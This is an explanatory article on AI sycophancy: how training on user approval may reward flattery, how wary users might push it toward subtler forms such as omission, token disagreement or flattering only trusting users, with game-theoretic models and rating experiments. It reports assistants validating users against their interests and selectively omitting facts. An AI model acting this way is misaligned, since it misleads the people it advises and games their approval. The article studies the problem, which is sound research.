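# Co-adaptation between skeptical users and AI assistants trained on their approval

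## How user approval shapes an assistant, and how users might push back

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's own interests warrant. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Developers shape these models partly with records of which answers people liked. People often like flattery, but they can also tire of it and start to rate it lower. Training may then stop rewarding flattery, or it may favour forms that users don't notice. No study has yet followed this whole cycle, so the evidence covers only parts of it.

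Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a café, adds "I wrote this", and asks for an opinion. The revenue forecast assumes every seat will be full from opening day, a serious flaw that a useful answer would raise first. An overtly sycophantic answer calls the plan brilliant and the numbers solid. An implicitly sycophantic answer might contain no praise. It doesn't question the forecast, but discusses the menu at length and suggests a shorter title page. This suggestion is token disagreement, minor criticism that makes an assistant look independent while leaving the user's main belief unchallenged. Both answers leave the user still trusting the forecast, but open praise at least gives a suspicious reader something to object to.

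In ordinary English, calling someone a sycophant implies a motive. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to ancient Athens and its rules on exporting figs, where it came to mean people who made false accusations for personal gain. Most AI researchers now use the word without implying a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, since studies can seldom observe intent. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to training data, training objectives and design choices.

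### From ratings to behaviour

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of turning a language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. They then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After that, they train it on approval, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

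In RLHF, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one or rates each. Any such measure of how much people like an answer is an approval signal. Because people are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on their judgments. It predicts how highly people would rate answers that nobody has read. The assistant then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

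A slight tilt in the ratings can have a large effect on an assistant's behavior. In the common design, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two numbers. Equal numbers give 50%. Suppose two reviews of the café plan are equally useful, but one opens with a compliment, and raters choose it 55 times in 100. A reward model that fits those choices will put the complimentary review about 0.2 ahead. That gap is the approval premium, the extra rating an answer receives because it flatters, with its usefulness held fixed. Even if no single rater likes compliments much, the reward model can add the same 0.2 for each new compliment, on thousands of requests that no rater ever saw, and the assistant becomes more likely to give them. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty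 for drifting far from the starting model. Yang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that it is an established finding that raters sometimes lean toward sycophantic answers.

The effect of approval on an assistant depends on who gives it. Paid raters compare answers as a job, usually under written instructions, and the answers concern someone else's plan, such as one for a café. End users, if they rate at all, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers about their own plans. A compliment to the plan's author will probably affect these two groups differently, whether it is the first or the hundredth. Wariness here means a user's readiness to suspect flattery and mark an answer down for it. If a developer trains only on paid ratings, millions of users could become wary without changing the training signal, unless the raters' tastes also changed. If the developer trains on thumbs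 ratings, wariness affects the signal directly, but only through the users who click. Reward models add a delay because they keep predicting the tastes people had when they gave the ratings.

Developers can also change an assistant directly. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable".

### The loop, link by link

For wary users to change the way an assistant flatters them, four things have to happen in a row.

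1. Users notice the flattery. They may not. A user can check a factual answer against an outside source, but Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, point out that one piece of advice gives little sign of whether a model affirms too much. The setting doesn't help either. Du and colleagues observe that an office flatterer often performs in front of colleagues, who may ridicule the display, while a chat with an assistant usually has no bystanders. Direct evidence on noticing was slow to arrive: when Batzner and colleagues reviewed the methods for measuring sycophancy, none of those methods measured how people perceive it.

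2. Noticing lowers the rating. People can see through a compliment and enjoy it anyway. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer lifted people's mood and their evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere or inaccurate.

3. The lower ratings reach training. This depends on the developer's choice of signal, and on how soon fresh ratings replace old ones.

4. Training changes the form of the flattery. A lower reward for open praise does not settle what takes its place. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the model already produces now and then, so a subtler form of flattery has to turn up among the samples before ratings can favour it.

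If any of these links fails, users' wariness doesn't change the flattery. If they all hold, several outcomes are possible, and they may differ between users. In one, users recognise flattery in all its forms and stop rewarding it, so the incentive to flatter fades. The assistant would then tell the café owner about the forecast.

Flattery may instead become subtler. This is likely where users penalize obvious praise but miss omissions. Calling a plan "brilliant" would then stop raising approval, while leaving out an unwelcome forecast would still raise it.

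Training could also produce targeting, in which the assistant flatters trusting users, who are least likely to question it, and gives wary users plain answers. Average ratings would stay high. To target users this way, the assistant would need a cue that separates the two groups, such as the wording of a request or a stored memory of earlier chats. Researchers already test for sensitivity to similar cues. In the identity-cue tests that Ye and colleagues describe, a user mentions a political affiliation or group membership without stating an opinion, and the testers check whether the answer changes.

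Assistants may instead become needlessly cold. If raters mark down every compliment, including deserved ones, a reward model trained on their choices will penalize deserved compliments in new answers too. Ye and colleagues warn that suppressing all warmth or hedging could remove behaviour that users need, such as comforting someone in distress or admitting uncertainty.

The number of open compliments would fall if assistants flattered users less, but also if they flattered them in less obvious ways. Any conclusion about whether sycophancy has declined therefore depends heavily on how researchers agree to define it.

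### Which behaviours count

Researchers have not agreed on much about sycophancy. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and classified the sycophantic behaviours in them by target and by explicitness. The target can be the user's position (claims, opinions, values) or the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings). Explicit sycophancy is open agreement or praise, while implicit sycophancy appears in framing, omission or tone. They then split positions into verifiable and subjective ones, and personal matters into traits and emotions. The grid below gives the number of papers that covered each kind of behaviour; a paper may appear in several cells.

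| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44: contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error | 30: adopts or endorses the user's opinion | 12: praises the user's ability, character or work | 11: endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not |
| Implicit | 11: carries on without correcting a flawed premise | 16: favours the user's view through framing, hedging or selective evidence | 1: shows deference or lowers its standards | 5: puts comfort first and avoids unwelcome feedback |

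Explicit behaviours take up 97 of the 130 entries. "Brilliant plan" is an example of praising the user's work, which 12 papers covered. Silence about the forecast is an example of leaving a premise uncorrected, which 11 covered. If the assistant had also lowered its standards because the café owner seemed to be a beginner, only one paper would have covered that behaviour. The review was not exhaustive, and its counts measure researchers' attention rather than how common each behaviour is. But if wary users do push flattery out of the top row, it will move to the behaviours that researchers have studied least.

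The same team asked 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, their ratings of particular behaviours varied widely. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the average across all 106 gave a stable ranking of the behaviours.

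Switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects had the highest mean score, 2.13. Selecting information to support the user's opinion (1.75) and unwarranted praise (1.74) scored nearly the same. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, and deferential language 0.21.

When the behaviour concerned the user's position, the experts judged implicit forms (1.20 on average) about as sycophantic as explicit ones (1.13). When it concerned the user as a person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit forms 0.14, which is nearly neutral. The statistical support for this difference is moderate. It was statistically significant (p = .027), but not when the researchers recoded all negative ratings as zero (p = .108), and the sample was mostly academic and two-thirds American. If the difference is real, an assistant could move from praising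 people to sparing their feelings, and many specialists would no longer call it sycophantic. Ordinary users may well judge this behaviour similarly and so not be wary of it, but the survey did not test this.

Of the experts, 88.7% also agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. Yang and colleagues later tested the first of these opinions on models saved after each stage of training and found evidence against it.

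### What the common benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks, or standard tests, come up repeatedly in this research, and each covers a different part of the grid.

Ethan Perez and colleagues built their benchmark around opinions. A simulated user gives a short autobiography that includes some beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of the model's choices that match the user's stated beliefs. The score can rise without anyone being wrong, so the benchmark detects when a model mirrors the user's views but not when it leaves something out.

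*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tests sycophancy on questions that have a right answer. The model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, and the user then disputes the reply. The rebuttals escalate from simple contradiction to a claim of authority, then a supporting argument, and finally a citation. Sycophancy is regressive when the model drops a correct answer, and progressive when it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, which seems harmless.

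ELEPHANT, the work of Cheng and colleagues, deals with advice, where often no correct answer exists. It measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", which is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person hopes to keep up in front of others. Another language model checks each answer for emotional validation, for indirectness where clear guidance was possible, and for acceptance of the user's framing, marking each one present or absent. It does the same for answers that people wrote to the same questions. The score is the average difference between the two, so that zero means the model affirms users as often as people do. (One set of prompts lacks human answers, and there the baseline is 50%.)

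Much of the material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. One user had been deceiving a girlfriend by pretending to be broke. GPT-4o cleared the user and added that the conduct, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Assistants can also criticize users, but only mildly. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, quote Gemini's answer to someone who had mocked a boyfriend over a gap in his knowledge. Gemini found the user not at fault but added "a tiny 'soft YTA' warning" (YTA is the forum's abbreviation for a guilty verdict).

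Validation and tact are often appropriate, so a high score on those measures need not mean the model overdoes them. High scores on ELEPHANT's fourth measure, moral sycophancy, are harder to defend as appropriate. The testers present the same quarrel from both sides and count the pairs in which the model tells whichever party is asking that they are not at fault.

SycEval ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least, a reversal that Klem and Peters also note. The comparison is imperfect because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Still, Ye and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: developers can train a model to keep its correct factual answers when users dispute them without changing how it responds to users' feelings and self-image. If so, a better SycEval score would be poor evidence that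 the assistant will tell the café owner about the forecast, because the owner never disputed anything and the assistant had given no correct answer to abandon.

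## What theory predicts when users learn to discount flattery

Edward Jones, whose 1964 book *Ingratiation* shaped the psychological study of flattery, described the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a flatterer stands to gain from someone, the more reason he has to flatter, and the more suspect his praise becomes. An employee's praise for the boss's speech, for example, is more suspect in the week of promotions. Betuel, a science journalist, writes that people in power are more likely to see a compliment as self-serving.

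People who are being flattered are worse than bystanders at spotting the flatterer's motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk writes that observers notice a flatterer quickly because they can see his dependence on the other person, while the person being praised enjoys it and doesn't look closely. An assistant's user is always the target, and doesn't have that dependence as a clue. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant has no rank and no self-interest in the ordinary sense. It also tends to agree with views the user has already stated, whereas a skilled human flatterer creates openings for praise.

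Users can still attribute flattery to the company's motives. Many users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged and subscribing. Others blamed the training process, and some had given up conversation and used the assistant only for practical tasks. A belief about the company's motive can make users warier of compliments in general, but it doesn't help them much in deciding which ones are undeserved.

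In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), consumers develop such wariness by forming beliefs, over a lifetime, about what persuaders want and which tactics they use. Once a shopper recognises "that coat really suits you" as a sales tactic, she stops treating it as an opinion about the coat. Friestad and Wright didn't assume that people always resist a tactic they recognise. If people learn about tactics one at a time, users should become wary of open compliments, which are common and easy to name, well before they become wary of omissions.

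In an experiment in Lyon, students rewarded agreement less when they knew it might be strategic, but they still rewarded it, and the ingratiation continued (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014, *Ingratiation*). Three students in each group answered quiz questions, and then a fourth gave one of them 10 points and the other two 5 each. The fourth student could look at the quiz scores and at everyone's opinions on a topic such as a carbon tax. In one version, the three could privately change their opinions after seeing the fourth student's, and the fourth student knew this. When their opinions differed at first, they moved closer to the fourth student's 57% of the time, compared with 32% when a random draw decided the points.

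### Discounting and inflation

Economists study a similar problem as a game of cheap talk, in which a sender knows something, a receiver acts on the sender's message, and the message affects the outcome only through the receiver's action. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. Suppose a reviewer knows how good a café plan is on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and wants the owner to think it is one point better than it is. If the owner believed the reviewer's grades, the reviewer would add a point. An owner who knows this subtracts a point, so the reviewer adds two, and soon the owner can't learn anything from exact grades.

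Coarser grades can still be credible, though in this example the reviewer can use at most two, "weak" for plans worth less than 3 and "good" for the rest. An owner who hears "weak" assumes the plan is worth 1.5, the middle of that range, and one who hears "good" assumes 6.5. If a plan is worth exactly 3, the reviewer would like the owner to believe it is worth 4, which is equally far from both estimates, so the reviewer gains nothing by moving the boundary. The owner's estimates are right on average, but the owner can't distinguish a plan worth 4 from one worth 9.

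Real audiences include people who take praise literally. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds such receivers to the game. The sender addresses a crowd and cares about its average response. In the simplest case, the true value is x, the sender wants the crowd to act as if it were x + b, and a share α of the crowd is credulous. The sender then reports x + b/α. With b = 1, that means adding 2 points when half the crowd is credulous and 10 points when a tenth is. Sophisticated receivers know the formula and subtract the excess, so the average response is α(x + b/α) + (1 − α)x, which equals x + b. The sender gets the response it wants, while credulous receivers overestimate the true value by b/α, an error that grows as their share of the crowd shrinks.

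In this model, flattery becomes more exaggerated, rather than subtler, as users grow warier. The result depends on a scale with no upper limit and on sophisticated receivers who correct for exaggeration without punishing it. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, removed the first condition. On a ten-point scale, a sender cannot add 2 to a 9, so the highest grades bunch together and reveal little, while lower grades can still carry exact information. When fewer receivers are naive, senders must exaggerate more, and the range of grades that carry exact information shrinks. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching people about biased advice may reduce the information they get, and that reducing the sender's bias avoids this problem. For assistants, that would mean removing the approval premium from training instead of relying on users to correct for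 it.

### A worked example with penalties

Ratings let users punish flattery as well as discount it. The numbers below are illustrative, though experiments have measured real approval premiums. Suppose flattery gains g rating points when the user doesn't notice it and loses 2 points when the user does, and let p be the chance of noticing. If an equally useful plain answer scores 0, flattery scores g(1 − p) − 2p on average.

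| Form of flattery | Gain if unnoticed (g) | Chance of noticing, early | Payoff, early | Chance of noticing, later | Payoff, later | Stops paying when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| Implicit | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

At first, overt flattery gets higher ratings than implicit flattery, so training on these ratings would favour phrases like "brilliant plan". Once users have learned to notice half of all overt flattery but only a tenth of omissions, implicit flattery gets the higher ratings. If users notice implicit flattery 10% of the time, the two forms are rated equally when users notice overt flattery 22% of the time, and at that point overt flattery still raises ratings. For plain answers to be rated highest, users would also have to notice nearly one omission in four. Omissions are harder to notice than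 compliments because the user has to know what is missing.

Some users become wary of flattery before others. Suppose wary users notice overt flattery half the time and everyone else notices it a tenth of the time. If an assistant openly flatters everyone, its average payoff is 0.70 − 1.2w, where w is the share of users who are wary. This stays positive until about 58% of users are wary. Flattering only trusting users, which some assistants have learned to do in training experiments, keeps the payoff positive beyond that point. When 80% of users are wary, flattering everyone loses 0.26 points on average, while flattering only the trusting fifth gains 0.14. At that share, the payoff from targeting is still positive if the assistant misjudges a quarter of each group.

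The 58% figure compares overt flattery only with plain answers. Suppose the assistant can also flatter implicitly, and wary users notice this 10% of the time and others 3%. Implicit flattery then beats untargeted overt flattery once about 17% of users are wary, so it could replace overt flattery while most users are still not wary. Wary users may also rate less often, or leave. If 70% of users are wary but rate half as often as the others, they supply only 54% of the ratings, which is below the 58% needed for plain answers to beat overt flattery.

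These results depend most on the size of the penalty, since people may recognise a compliment and like it anyway. If noticed flattery lowered ratings by only 0.5 points, overt flattery would raise the average rating until users noticed two-thirds of it. With no penalty, wariness would never remove the reward. The example also assumes that learning to notice praise does little to help people notice omissions. If p rose to 0.50 for both forms, implicit flattery would lose 0.70 points and plain answers would score highest.

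A plain answer may score below 0, since telling the café owner that the forecast is hopeless could lose points however useful the warning is. If it lost 0.3 points, overt flattery would outscore honesty until p reached 0.43, and implicit flattery would do so until p reached 0.35. Users might then need to become much better at noticing flattery before honest answers scored higher.

### Sincere praise and token disagreement

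Even when a plan really is brilliant, a user who can't judge it can't tell deserved praise from flattery. The user is therefore just as suspicious of a sincere "brilliant", which in the later stage of the example also loses half a point on average.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a similar problem with an advisor who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. If the decision maker thinks the advisor might be biased toward one option, the advisor has a reason to lie to avoid looking biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Ratings can create the same pressure on an AI assistant, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Its cautious review of an excellent plan would then look just like its cautious review of a mediocre one, and the plan's owner would learn little from either.

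Flattery can also survive when it is disguised. Ithai Stern and James Westphal studied how executives win seats on company boards, starting by interviewing 42 managers and chief executives. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) lists the tactics they identified, which include arguing before accepting a manager's opinion and phrasing praise as a request for advice, as in "How were you able to close that deal so successfully?" These tactics won board seats only when the target didn't recognise that the flatterer was seeking a favour.

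Token disagreement works much like arguing first. Suppose a criticism of the café plan's title page lowers the value of the surrounding praise from 1.0 to 0.9 but also cuts the chance that the user notices the flattery from 50% to 20%. The payoff then rises from −0.50 to 0.32. These numbers are again only illustrative. The advantage would last only until users learned to recognise the trick, which they could do by asking whether a criticism would change any decision.

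Comparing two answers side by side might reward honesty more reliably. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) analyse a judge choosing between an expert and a "quack" who knows nothing, both of whom want only to be chosen. The paper applies this to human raters choosing between two chatbots, only one of which has access to the facts. The true answer lies between −1 and 1, and the judge knows it to within some margin. If only one answer falls inside that margin, she picks it. If both do, she can't tell which is better, and her tie-breaking rule determines how the speakers behave.

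If she tosses a coin to choose between two plausible answers, the quack does best by pandering, which means giving a moderate answer because she is more likely to find it plausible. If she instead favours the more extreme answer by the right amount, the quack gains nothing by pandering and the expert does best by telling the truth. With a margin of 0.25, she becomes certain of the true answer 77% of the time and picks the quack 11% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement, including a longer debate, would help her identify the expert more often.

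The proof concerns the best equilibrium for the judge, but the game also has equilibria in which nobody says anything informative. The quack panders again when some true answers are more common than others, or when the judge starts with a better opinion of one speaker. The judge in the game cares only about finding the expert and does not enjoy praise. In ordinary RLHF, the two answers often come from the same model, so there may be no expert to find. Still, the result shows that pleasing a rater need not lead to flattery if the rater rewards surprising answers that fit the evidence.

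### When both sides keep adjusting

The worked example compares two moments, but users and assistants may keep responding to each other. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters studied a problem of this kind in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A decision maker announces a rule for judging people, who then change whatever the rule measures if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. For example, if a school admits pupils based on how many books their parents own, parents buy more books to improve their children's chances. The best rule accounts for these responses in advance.

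When users learn to discount flattery, their habit of marking down certain answers acts as the rule, and training produces the assistant's response to it. (Research on recommender systems also covers the reverse case, in which users act strategically toward the algorithm.) An assistant can easily avoid a penalty on superlatives without mentioning the forecast. Rewarding answers that name the plan's most serious flaw is harder to evade, but users can do this only if they can recognise that flaw.

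Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt addressed the repeated version in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They considered models whose use changes the data on which developers will train the next version. Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people produce once it is in use, and ℓ for the loss that training tries to minimise, which could be the negative of a user's rating. A performatively stable model θ* is the best one for the data it has itself brought about:

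θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

A performatively optimal model minimises the same loss with z drawn from D(θ), so it accounts for how each possible model would change people's behaviour. It can differ from a performatively stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and people's behaviour changes only slightly when the model does. If people react strongly, retraining may cycle or diverge. The loss functions of large language models are not convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for assistants. Even if retraining converged to a model that it no longer changed, the assistant could still be dishonest, because the loss measures approval.

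An extension of the flattery example, again with invented numbers, shows this. Suppose the chance that users notice overt flattery rises linearly from 10% when it is very rare to 50% when every answer contains it, while the chance that they notice implicit flattery stays at 10%. The two forms have the same average payoff, 0.34, when 30% of answers use overt flattery and 70% use implicit flattery. Training in small steps would settle at this mixture, in which every answer flatters. If the developer instead switched entirely to the form with the higher payoff each time, the assistant would alternate between all-overt and all-implicit flattery.

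A developer that anticipated users' reactions would earn the most approval with a different mixture, using overt flattery in only 15% of answers and implicit flattery in the rest. This would keep users less alert to overt flattery and raise the average payoff to about 0.37. Overt flattery can also return only if users become less alert to compliments once these are rare. If they stay alert, overt flattery keeps earning less approval than implicit flattery, and the assistant settles on the implicit form alone.

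### Does knowing about sycophancy protect a rational user?

So far p has been a given number. Two papers from 2026 examine what a perfectly rational user could infer from a sycophantic assistant's answers. Both model users as Bayesians, who revise their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what they assume about its source.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) starts with a user who doesn't know about the assistant's bias. The user states a hypothesis, and the assistant supplies examples that fit it instead of examples drawn from the world. Across many such users, each hypothesis comes up as often as people already believe it, so the examples appear exactly as often as people expected and average belief doesn't change. But an individual who sticks with one hypothesis keeps seeing examples that fit it and becomes more confident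 without getting closer to the truth.

An experiment gave 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and received two more sequences from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, while the random group's fell by 56.8. When the chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the default. This fits the idea that choosing convenient examples can mislead people without extra praise, although the puzzle was abstract and took about five minutes.

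*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) also models users who suspect the bias. The question has two possible answers, and the user starts with 50% confidence in each. In each round the user voices an opinion and the bot, which has two relevant facts, reports one. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 0.6. An impartial bot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion and may make it up. Chandra and colleagues ran the simulations for 100 rounds and counted how often users became at least 99% confident in the false answer. A naive user, who thinks the bot is impartial, reaches that confidence after seeing 12 more facts for the false answer than against it.

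Preventing the bot from inventing facts helps but doesn't solve the problem. When a user voices the false opinion, a bot restricted to true facts can support it unless both available facts point the other way, which happens 36% of the time. A bot that always flatters therefore shows the user supporting facts 64% of the time. If the false opinion were correct, an impartial bot would show supporting facts 60% of the time, so the user sees much the same evidence as if the opinion were right.

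The informed users in the simulations knew that the bot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. They reached false certainty much less often than naive users. When the bot could invent facts, their risk was higher than with an impartial bot if 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates the risk fell, because constant agreement was easy to detect. When the bot could state only true facts, their risk was higher than with an impartial bot at rates from 20% upward, and selected truths were more likely to mislead them than inventions. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves weaker statistical evidence of sycophancy than inventing them.

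This is the closest formal support for the prediction that wariness favours implicit sycophancy, but it covers only part of the co-adaptation. The bot doesn't adapt to informed users and keeps choosing replies that would please a naive one. The simulation includes no ratings or training, so it shows which form of flattery still works on suspicious users, but not whether training would produce it. The simulated user also has no other source of information, while the café owner could ask an accountant.

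A persuasion game between language models in *Verification Required* (2026) shows one way such a shift might happen. A disclosure rule largely stopped a Grok model from making things up when it tried to persuade a GPT-5 model, but the Grok model then omitted unfavourable attributes instead. A Gemini model that relied heavily on omission made receivers more sceptical and persuaded them less well. Omissions may be easier to notice in a game with a fixed list of attributes, because the receiver knows what the sender could have disclosed, whereas the café owner has no such list.

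Real advice also contains more than these models account for. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as dividing money and forecasting stock prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the chats moved people away from their first leanings and brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the reverse.

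A chatbot with a 63% bias still gives nearly two in five of its arguments for the other side, whereas a fully sycophantic bot in the Bayesian models gives the user contrary evidence only when it has nothing else to report. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, but choices did not become more polarised than without a chat. For single decisions, slanted advice can therefore still be better than none. These tasks did not test repeated exchanges with the same bot, however, and the simulated users became deluded over as many as 100 rounds of them.

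## Experiments on how people rate flattering assistants

The predictions above depend on how often people notice flattery and how much noticing it lowers their ratings. In an early study, *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. People responded more positively to insincere praise than to generic feedback, and about as positively to it as to praise they knew to be sincere.

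Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) studied how people react to flattery they see through. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they worked, 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. Chan and Sengupta measured the students' instant reactions and their considered opinions, then asked about the store again three days later. People took the store's obvious motive into account in their considered opinions, but their favourable first reactions persisted alongside those opinions. *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the American Marketing Association's summary of the research, adds that the first reaction had more influence.

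If AI users react in the same way, wariness will lower some approval signals more than others. A paid rater probably gives a considered opinion, but a quick thumbs-up or a decision to come back the next day may follow the user's first reaction. Training on those signals would then keep rewarding flattery that the user had already recognised.

### What people notice

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes. For half the participants, the chatbot gave both pros and cons throughout; for the other half, it found out what they thought and then argued only for that side. Within each half, the chatbot either complimented participants with lines such as "That's an excellent point!" or kept to a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how artificial,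 insincere or out to please them the chatbot had seemed, and Sun and Wang turned these ratings into an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| | Chatbot gave both sides | Chatbot argued the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When the chatbot complimented participants, arguing only their side made it seem less authentic to them. Without compliments, they found one-sided support more authentic than a balanced discussion. Selecting arguments to suit the user is a form of implicit sycophancy, so this experiment directly supports the idea that people object to flattery mainly when they can see it.

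The evidence is not strong, though. The pattern was statistically significant (p = .033) but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in authenticity scores. The effect on trust was indirect, operating through authenticity in a statistical model, and the interval estimate for trust in the chatbot's competence only just excluded zero. Compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a person, which raised trust. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81, so heavier praise might have produced a larger reaction.

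In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people in three samples to read conversations between a chatbot and another person and describe how the chatbot behaved. The researchers used the answers to build an eight-item questionnaire that measures obsequiousness, uncritical agreement and excitement. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions, and excitement means enthusiasm about the conversation.

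In the second and third samples, the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Readers easily told the two versions apart. In the second sample, they rated the flattering version 3.82 out of 5 for obsequiousness and the challenging one 2.17. For uncritical agreement, the scores were 4.46 and 2.70. But the three parts correlated very differently with readers' opinions of the chatbot. The table gives these correlations, which run from −1 to 1, for the second sample and then the third.

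| | Trust | Intention to use | Liking | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.20, −0.27 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.02, 0.05 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Readers distrusted chatbots that seemed obsequious and trusted enthusiastic ones, but uncritical agreement, such as never questioning the café forecast, made almost no difference to their trust. They could see this failure in other people's chats, yet they tended to rate chatbots that agreed uncritically as more empathetic (a correlation of 0.34 in both samples).

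Part of the dislike of obsequiousness comes from the wording, since agreeing that a chatbot "showed excessive flattery" already expresses disapproval. Readers who distrusted a chatbot for some other reason may also have been quicker to call its compliments excessive. The correlations therefore don't measure the penalty for noticed flattery that the payoff example had to assume. These readers were also judging praise directed at other people.

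### Approval compared with criticism

People who receive the flattery themselves often rate it well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum described earlier, where readers had found the writer at fault. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Another 801 read the same kinds of reply, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. The remaining 800 spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past with a GPT-4o chatbot. The team's 2025 preprint, which has the same title, covered 1,604 participants because it lacked the experiment on who had written the reply.

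In the live chats, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who got the critical one. They were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions, and they placed 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity. The advice also made them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

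Few participants seem to have recognised the bias. According to the preprint, participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as they did the critical chatbot. In the experiment on authorship, a sycophantic reply had more influence on people who believed the advice giver was objective.

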